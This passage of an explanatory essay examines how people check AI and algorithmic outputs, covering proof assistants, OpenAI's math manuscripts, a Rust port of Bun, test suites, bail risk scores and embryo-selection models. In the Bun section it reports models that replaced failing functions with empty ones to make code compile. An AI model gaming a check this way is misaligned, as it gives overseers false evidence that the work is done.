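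The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a specific question about each fact. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would find about 55 of them, miss about 95, and raise about 53 false alarms. The thresholds also had to be reset for notes from commercial scribes.

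Some software links each sentence of a note to the matching part of the recording, which could help readers catch false statements faster. But the links don't help readers find omissions unless the software also shows which parts of the recording it did not use.

Legal research tools that retrieve real decisions before writing an answer already offer something similar. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which such tools still gave false or misleading answers 17–33% of the time. Charlotin lists a New York lawyer fined $2,500 over seven invented cases attributed to a LexisNexis tool. Better sources lower the error rate but may make lawyers less inclined to check.

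A program that looks up every citation would address invented cases more directly. It would need only an ordinary search of a legal database, and fatigue would not affect it. Charlotin has developed a commercial checker of this kind. A court could run one on every filing, so the check would no longer depend on the lawyer's diligence.

### Understanding or effort

An interpretable model would have done little to help the lawyer in Louisiana. His clerk had already shown him that the draft contained invented quotations, so he knew the model could make them up. He could have compared the rest with the published decisions without knowing why the model had invented any.

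The doctors' errors are harder to blame on a lack of effort. Some probably skimmed the drafts, but others may have read the message about the sick child carefully and not thought of ketoacidosis. To catch that error, a doctor had to make the diagnosis herself, with a plausible wrong answer already in front of her. More doctors might have caught it if the model had shown which symptoms it used and which it ignored, provided that they read this account and that it described the model's reasoning correctly.

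A separate interpretable model might be more useful. Doctors could agree on a short list of warning signs, and software could mark any message that mentions one before a language model drafts a reply. Anyone could read the list and see what it left out. The software would miss messages from patients who described their symptoms in unexpected words, so a doctor would still have to read each message, preferably before seeing the draft.

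## Proofs and programs checked by machine

A program that looks up citations can confirm that a court case exists, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the case supports the argument. In mathematics, a program can check the argument itself, however long it is. The result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, so an AI model's opacity is no reason to doubt a proof that passes. Programs can check other programs too, though usually much less thoroughly.

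### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Lean, the one OpenAI uses, the author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms (basic assumptions) or theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

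Take the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by repeatedly adding one, so 3 means 2 + 1 and 4 means 3 + 1. Two rules define addition: $n+0=n$, and $n+(m+1)=(n+m)+1$. The proof is then

$$2+2 = 2+(1+1) = (2+1)+1 = 3+1 = 4$$

The kernel can match each equals sign to a definition or a rule. If the proof ended in 5, no definition or rule would justify the last step, and the kernel would reject the proof.

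Serious proofs need far more steps than anyone wants to write out. Mathematicians use automated helpers to fill in the routine steps, and an AI model can write the whole proof. Either can make mistakes, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof that results. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and anyone who doubts it can check the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote.

Unless it has a bug, the kernel catches every invalid step, and it never turns a valid proof into an invalid one. It can't repair an invalid proof, but the model can keep trying until a proof passes, and the kernel applies the same checks to every attempt.

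Computer scientists had a related idea long before language models. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell and co-authors (2011) argue that a program should return each result with a certificate, meaning evidence that makes the result easy to check. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. The user can easily confirm that 21 divides both, but not that no larger number does. A certifying program would also return the numbers −3 and 7, because

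$$(-3)\times 1071 + 7\times 462 = 21$$

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The user can check the answer with two divisions and one sum, without knowing how the program works.

A Lean proof is a certificate in this sense. A label such as "probably malignant" comes without one, so a radiologist has to read the scan again to check it. Many other results have no convenient certificate. If a program proposes a delivery route, anyone can add up its length, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no shorter route exists.

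### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement means what its author intended.

Subtraction is a well-known source of misreading in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 (so 3 − 4 is 0). For example, the kernel will accept a proof that $n-(n+1)$ is less than 1 for every natural number $n$. A reader will probably agree, since $n-(n+1)$ is ordinarily −1. But in Lean it is 0, so the statement is true for a reason the reader did not have in mind.

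That misunderstanding is harmless, but small changes make it serious. Lean also accepts that $n-(n+1)$ equals 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Worse, an author might write a theorem stating that if $n-(n+1)$ is less than 0, then some famous conjecture holds. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition is never met and the theorem is true whatever comes after "then". The kernel would accept it, but that wouldn't show whether the conjecture is true.

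To catch this, someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. She can also test the definitions by trying to prove simple facts in Lean that should follow from them. For example, if she can't prove that 3 − 4 is −1, she has found the problem.

As another safeguard, people can write the formal statement before a model attempts the proof. In May 2025, Google DeepMind started a public collection of formal statements of unsolved problems, as Boris recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. A model that proves one of these statements can't have changed it to suit the proof, but the people who wrote it may have made a mistake.

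noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also warns about gaps and added axioms. An author can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, or assume the hard part of the theorem as an extra axiom. These are easier to find than a wrong statement, because software can search for them. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry" at all.

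### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

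About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) puts the number at 300, and 719 manuscripts remained after three withdrawals. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that some results without Lean proofs could be wrong, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI has promised to correct errors quickly, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company will add more Lean proofs as they become available.

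OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the issues in an internal audit.

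These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure includes only what people had found in the first two days, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

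People may take a long time to find these errors. In the Infobae article, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the manuscripts AI garbage, and Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a colleague could not understand the one on a favourite problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already acknowledged, in discussing ten earlier proof attempts, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If an expert needed one week for each of the 419 manuscripts counted as having no Lean proof, checking them all would take one person about eight years. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the model produced each result for $100 to $1,000. OpenAI uses the model to find the proofs, but mathematicians outside the company do most of the checking.

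Some reports overstate how completely the results were checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them.

The results with Lean proofs are much better supported, but people still need to read them. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof of a main result also doesn't check the manuscript's other claims.

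### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to write and verify a Lean version.

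A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the proof in the paper with the Lean version and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The result is therefore probably correct. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method is reading an argument that the kernel never checked, and the Lean proof may make her less suspicious of it. The same misunderstanding can also appear in both the paper and the formal proof. OpenAI staff wrote the manuscripts for the August results with the same model that later produced the Lean versions, according to the announcement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

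On 26 October, OpenAI claimed another major result, that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical foundation. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outside mathematicians can't check it, so they have no more reason to accept the claim than if the proof were impossible to check.

An interpretable model would not make a Lean proof any more certain, but it might help people judge OpenAI's claims about its model, such as the claim that one agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted by Engadget, that such claims remain unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Mathematicians mostly complain, though, that they can't follow the proofs, and better writing would help with that even if the model stayed opaque.

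### Tests check only some cases

Some programmers prove that small, critical programs meet a formal specification. Few projects have a precise statement of everything their software should do, so most rely on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It provides no direct evidence about other inputs.

If a fault affects a share $p$ of inputs, and $N$ tests use inputs chosen at random, the chance that every test misses it is

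$$(1-p)^N$$

A set of 60,000 random tests has a 55% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 100,000. Programmers do better when they aim tests at cases they expect to cause trouble, but this does little to expose faults nobody thought of.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used Anthropic's model Claude and a large set of tests to translate Bun from Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in Bun's 535,496 lines had caused many leaks and crashes. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the translation took 11 days. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and most of the figures come from him.

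The first check was Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run. It found about 16,000 errors. The compiler rules out some kinds of memory mistake for every input, so for those mistakes it works more like Lean's kernel than like a test. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't verify.

Sumner had asked the models to get the code to compile, and they replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones instead of fixing the errors. They stopped after he changed the instructions. The same problem can arise in training, when developers reward a model for passing a check.

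Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same ones on the new version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. At first, 972 of the test files failed, but two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

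Even so, the port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the released version, so Bun stopped adding the file there, though developers' debugging versions still worked. In another case, a model had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

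The tests had missed many bugs in the old version too, and the new version fixes 128 that were still present in the last Zig release. Sumner's team has since run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, leading to about 15 more fixes.

### Reviewing a million lines

The port added just over a million lines of code. If one person read 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner instead had at least two other copies of Claude review each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. He checked whether they were catching real differences and read much of the code himself alongside the original.

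These reviewers caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same memory twice. But copies of one model may miss the same bugs, so approvals from two copies are weaker evidence than approvals from two people with different experience. Sumner does not give a detection rate for the models or himself.

Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Anyone could check the new program against the old one by running both on the same input and comparing the results. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against. The models had also kept the new code close to the old, so the team could read it easily even though the models themselves remained opaque.

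The 19 regressions are only the known ones, and the new version was still a preview when Sumner wrote. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been running on it since June, and by his account hardly anyone noticed. All 19 have been fixed. Errors are easier to fix in software than in radiotherapy, where the patient may already have received the dose.

### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

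Bun's team had built up its tests over years. Some tests are less reliable. AI developers have compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the set, covering 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

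That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 is probably different, because OpenAI audited the problems where faulty tests were most likely to show up as failures. In everyday work, a programmer who trusts a faulty test will change correct code until the test passes, which raises $f$, the chance that checking spoils a good output.

Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. A maintainer may reject code because it breaks something the tests don't cover, or because it will be hard to change later. More tests might catch the first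 problem but not the second. The solutions came from 2024 and 2025 models, so newer models may do better.

### Twice as many changes to review

As AI makes code easier to write, people have more of it to review. A July 2026 study by He and co-authors (not the team behind the heart trial) looked at 802 developers. Their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share of pull requests merged stayed flat, and so did the share later reverted, or undone.

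This is somewhat reassuring, because if reviewers had started approving many obviously broken changes, their colleagues would probably have reverted more of them. But flat revert rates still mean about twice as many reverted changes in total. And if the team spends as many hours on review as before, each pull request gets less than half as much attention.

The revert rate also depends on how often people notice a fault after the merge and how they respond. If $R$ is the share of merged changes with a fault, and $v$ is the chance that somebody finds the fault and undoes the change, then the revert rate is roughly

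$$R \times v$$

If 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers undo half of those, the revert rate is 2%. It is still 2% if the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and busier developers undo only a quarter of them. But the team now merges 2,090 changes for every 1,000 it merged before. With 6% of those left faulty instead of 2%, the number of faulty changes remaining in the code would rise from 20 to about 125.

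Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the one that caused it. Sumner's team fixed the 19 regressions in Bun this way, so none of them would have raised the project's revert rate. Security holes can go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted.

As with the heart outlines, better drafts could make it harder to notice that reviewers are checking less carefully. A team could test for this by planting known faults in some pull requests, as researchers did with radiotherapy contours. Before merging the code, the team would remove any planted faults that the reviewers missed.

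## Risk scores and embryo selection, where the outcome cannot be seen in time

A judge deciding whether to free a defendant before trial cannot check a risk score the way a programmer can check a program by running it. The score predicts what the defendant will do over the coming months, so there is no outcome yet to compare it with.

A radiologist reading a mammogram also often has to wait to learn whether the reading was right, but the patient already either has cancer or doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls such tasks diagnostic, and calls tasks that concern the future prognostic. In a prognostic task, some uncertainty remains however much the forecaster knows.

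Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because many risk scores are probabilities. One score that Rudin presents adds up points for age and prior arrests, and a total of one point means a 50% chance of arrest within three years of release. Whether or not a man with one point is arrested in that time, the outcome doesn't show that his score was wrong. Researchers can validate the scoring method by seeing whether police arrest about half of a group of a thousand such people, but this doesn't check the output for any one person.

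### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even validation is difficult here. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have. In this selective-labels problem, the decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome (a "label"), so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group.

Suppose judges release a share $s$ of the defendants whom a score marks as high-risk. If $m_r$ is the share of the released group who miss a court date or get arrested, and $m_d$ is the share of the jailed group who would have done so, the rate for the whole group is

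$$m = s\,m_r + (1-s)\,m_d$$

The court's records contain $s$ and $m_r$ but not $m_d$. Say the score marks 200 people as high-risk, the judges release 100 of them, and 30 of those miss court or get arrested. The rate for all 200 depends on whom the judges kept in jail:

| Whom the judges jailed | Jailed people who would have failed | Rate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the riskier ones | 60 of 100 | 45% |
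| A random half | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Mostly the safer ones | 10 of 100 | 20% |

The records look the same in all three cases. Without any assumption about the jailed group, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether judges are right to override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated the share of bail judges in one American city who did worse than the algorithm that advised them. With only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

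Judges also get one-sided feedback. A judge may well hear about it if someone she frees commits a crime, but she never finds out that someone she jailed would have turned up to court and harmed nobody. She can therefore become stricter with experience without becoming more accurate.

### A secret score and a wrong answer on a form

COMPAS is a set of scores that American courts and parole boards use to judge, among other things, how likely someone is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, treats the formula as a trade secret. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation describes a weighted sum, so Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published the formula.

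The COMPAS scores for general and violent reoffending each use 26 questionnaire items plus two ages, according to the documentation cited in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). Critics often say that COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, but that figure is close to the paper's count for the whole questionnaire, which is 137 items. The smaller number weakens Rudin's argument that more than half of such forms will contain a mistake. If staff get 1% of answers wrong, the chance of a mistake among the 26 items used for a score is about 23%, which is still high for a decision about someone's freedom.

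*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes one such mistake in the case of Glenn Rodríguez. He had spent 26 years in prison for his part in a fatal robbery when he was 16, and had not broken a prison rule for a decade. In July 2016 a parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. A staff member had wrongly ticked "yes" on question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

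Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but couldn't calculate how much it affected his score, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1, on a scale of ten, when staff changed only that answer. Rodríguez then persuaded the official in charge that the answer on his form was wrong, but nobody issued a new score. At his next hearing, in January 2017, the board still had the old score but released him anyway.

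So a person could check this input, and the board could override the score. But because the formula was secret, Rodríguez could not show that the error had changed his result. Publishing the formula would not have solved every problem, because question 19 asks for an opinion, and two honest staff members could answer it differently.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell errors from correct results that look odd. In Florida records, Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal histories who had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. They suspect that inputs were wrong or missing, but they can't rule out another explanation because they had to reconstruct the formula from incomplete data.

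### What a three-rule model lets people check

Rudin argues that a far simpler model predicts about as well as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
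- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and of false alarms. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared black boxes with interpretable models on 12 prediction tasks, covering six types of crime over two periods. Black boxes did not do significantly better on any of the tasks, and several interpretable models were more accurate than COMPAS. But models built in Florida or Kentucky tended to do worse in the other state, so a court can't assume that a rule that works well elsewhere will work as well locally. Rudin is an author of both papers, and the finding also agrees with her work on the electrical grid.

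Suppose a court applies the rules to a 22-year-old woman whose record shows two prior offences, and they predict an arrest. Her lawyer finds that one of the offences belongs to someone else with the same name. With one prior offence, the prediction changes to no arrest, and the lawyer can demonstrate this in a minute. If her client were 30 with six prior offences on record, she could see just as quickly that removing one would change nothing. Rodríguez needed other prisoners' forms to work out whether an error affected his result.

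Anyone who reads the rules can also see that they leave out the current charge. The COMPAS scores for reoffending leave it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. One man in the Florida records was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier crimes and received the lowest score. A judge who can read the rules will at least see that she has to consider the charge separately, and that doing so won't count it twice. She still has to guess how much the charge should change her estimate of the risk.

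Visible inputs help only if somebody compares them with the record. San Francisco used a nine-question form to advise on release before trial. In July 2017, ABC7 News reports, staff showed the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a score for a man facing firearms charges, but the form had a wrong answer about whether he had served an earlier sentence. He went free and five days later allegedly took part in a fatal shooting. Lee (2017), in *Letter offers window into mistaken release*, reports that the agency admitted the error and believed a correct score would have kept him in custody.

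Checking the inputs also does not show whether the forecast is right. The three-rule model predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man in the county, but many of them will never be arrested, and checking their ages will not show which ones.

### Choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) has the same problem. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory, and typically two to four embryos develop far enough for transfer. An embryologist chooses one to place in the uterus. In Britain, about 26% of treatment cycles lead to a live birth. Some clinics have begun using AI models to rank the embryos from photographs or time-lapse video.

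The embryologist can't check the model's ranking by examining the images more closely, because they don't show which embryo will become a baby. If the transfer fails, she still doesn't know whether another embryo would have succeeded or whether the mother's health would have caused any transfer to fail. Clinics freeze viable spare embryos and learn how some of them do from later transfers, but they never learn how the discarded embryos would have done.

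These gaps can make a model look much better than it is. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) discusses IVY, a model that had an AUC of 0.93 when Tran, Cooke and Illingworth tested it. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the embryos in the data were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them anyway.

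A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of the failures are obviously poor embryos, which the model always ranks below the successes, and that it can only guess among the rest. Its AUC is then

$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.9$$

This model would look outstanding on paper and be useless to an embryologist, who needs help choosing among the good ones.

Because pregnancy outcomes were unknown, Khosravi and co-authors used embryologists' opinions as the ground truth. Their model distinguished good embryos from poor ones with 97% accuracy, but that figure excludes the fair embryos in between. The model also learned to match embryologists' judgement, which is a weak guide to live births.

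Random assignment makes it possible to evaluate a model despite the missing outcomes, as in the Swedish screening trial. If a clinic randomly assigns patients to have their embryo chosen by the model or by an embryologist, it can compare the two groups' pregnancy rates without knowing what the rejected embryos would have done. Afnan and colleagues found no published trial of this kind in 2021. Illingworth and co-authors (2024) reported one with 1,066 patients, in which 46.5% became pregnant when a model chose the embryo and 48.2% when embryologists did. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did not establish that the model was about as good as the embryologists.

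Afnan and colleagues want interpretable models in IVF. They see promise in using separate neural networks to measure features of the embryo, and they suggest feeding the measurements into a simple score. An embryologist could compare each measurement with the image, much as a cardiologist checks an outline before software turns it into a number. The networks could stay opaque because she could check their outputs. She still couldn't check the final forecast, but she would know that the measurements used to make it were correct.

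Interpretability could also expose an unwanted bias. Male and female embryos reportedly develop at slightly different speeds, so a model that gives faster-growing embryos higher scores might favour one sex without anyone intending it. Nobody could detect this from a single choice, so a clinic using a black-box model might have to wait for an uneven sex ratio among births, and then show that the model had caused it.

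### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers some evidence that people can correct a bad forecast, although the other evidence so far suggests they have little chance of doing so. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records to estimate how likely the child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimate for removal is high enough, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the case down.

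For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and these false inputs made some of the model's scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterward they chose more of the cases with high correct scores, so they had not ignored it. Yet they often departed from faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

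Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. A wrongly labelled report can still deserve investigation, so the 57% is not an error rate. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

The study can't show whether the workers noticed that a score was wrong. They may have based their decisions on the call and the records and given the score little attention. Children benefit either way, but a worker who never noticed the fault would not have reported it.

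Selective labels also limit the study, because nobody visited the families whose reports the call workers turned down. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This suggests, but can't confirm, that the call workers had chosen well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly credit the workers' access to other information. The workers could listen to the caller and open the same county records, which still held the correct figures. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, and new staff without that experience might not do as well. The tool didn't show its inputs or explain its scores. The researchers think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to trust the false zeros and stop opening the records.

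### Judges who overrode a bail score

Angelova and colleagues studied a harder kind of correction, in which bail judges in one city received correctly calculated risk scores and had to decide when they could make a better forecast themselves. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. They rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

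To deal with the selective labels, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes of those cases were almost completely known. Because of the random assignment, these defendants resembled those whom stricter judges jailed. The researchers extrapolated from the known outcomes to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below that score. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they could compare a judge who released 80% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest scores, so she wouldn't look worse merely for being lenient.

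Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, overrides raised the number of people who missed court or got arrested by about 24 per 1,000 released, compared with following the algorithm's ranking. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

This counts against part of Rudin's case. The score was a simple sum of points for things like age and past arrests, and it predicted almost as well as a much more complicated model, as she would expect. The judges had training in how it worked and a report listing every factor. They saw only totals from 1 to 6, but they could calculate the detailed score themselves. They also had facts that the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant was homeless, but most judges made the forecast worse by adding those facts.

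The better and worse judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in their results.

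The estimates assume that judges pursue the goal the law sets them. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so they probably aren't explained by judges weighing those two outcomes differently. But an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, and the judges had unusually little information. They usually decided from the report, before a hearing of less than five minutes.

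The two studies suggest that the value of human review depends on what the reviewer has to correct. The call workers in Allegheny could look up facts that the software had wrong, while the judges had to out-predict a good model with little extra information. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions mainly with a correctly calculated score, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared them with what defendants did. The call workers might have looked worse if their decisions had also been compared with outcomes.

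On these figures, replacing the judges with the algorithm would reduce missed court dates and arrests, but it would also remove anyone who might notice a fault like Allegheny's. Nor can a court keep only the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. A court could instead let judges correct inputs freely, but allow other overrides only when they are based on facts that have proved useful.

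Putting more pressure on judges seems unlikely to work. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in how released defendants behaved. Agreement with an algorithm also isn't evidence that a judge checked its recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that, in borderline cases, advice to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. One possible reason is that a judge who follows official advice has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime.

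### What the law asks of the reviewer

Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some clinical decision software from medical device rules. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance advises developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. It also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

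The exemption is almost the reverse of the one Rudin and her co-authors proposed in 2021. A program that outlines the heart remains regulated even though a cardiologist can see its mistakes, while a score that forecasts a patient's illness from her records may be exempt even though nobody can yet tell whether the forecast is right. The statute deals with the basis of the advice, so it protects patients from wrong inputs and faulty reasoning that a clinician can recognise, but much less from a sensible-looking score that predicts badly.

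The European Union's AI Act relies more on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. High-risk systems include some that help police assess whether a person will reoffend. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

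Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The bail judges had nearly everything it requires, including training and full power to reject the advice, and most of them still made the forecasts worse.

Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms at the University of Michigan, had already made this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and letting officials blame the reviewer when it fails. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

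The Allegheny study suggests that Green's view of human reviewers is slightly too pessimistic, at least where they can look up the inputs. But it also supports his demand for evidence, since nobody could have known how the call workers would handle miscalculated scores until a fault produced them. An agency could run the same test on purpose by altering a few inputs in old cases, much as researchers planted errors in radiotherapy contours. Testing whether staff can improve on a correctly calculated forecast takes longer, because the agency would have to assign cases at random, wait months for the outcomes and then estimate any that its own decisions had kept it from observing.

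## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes that people who can follow a model's reasoning will catch more of its mistakes. The bail judges could follow their risk score, and most of them still made its forecasts worse. But nobody compared them with judges who used the same score without seeing its formula. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison in experiments, by showing some people how a model works and hiding it from others.

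### Too many bathrooms

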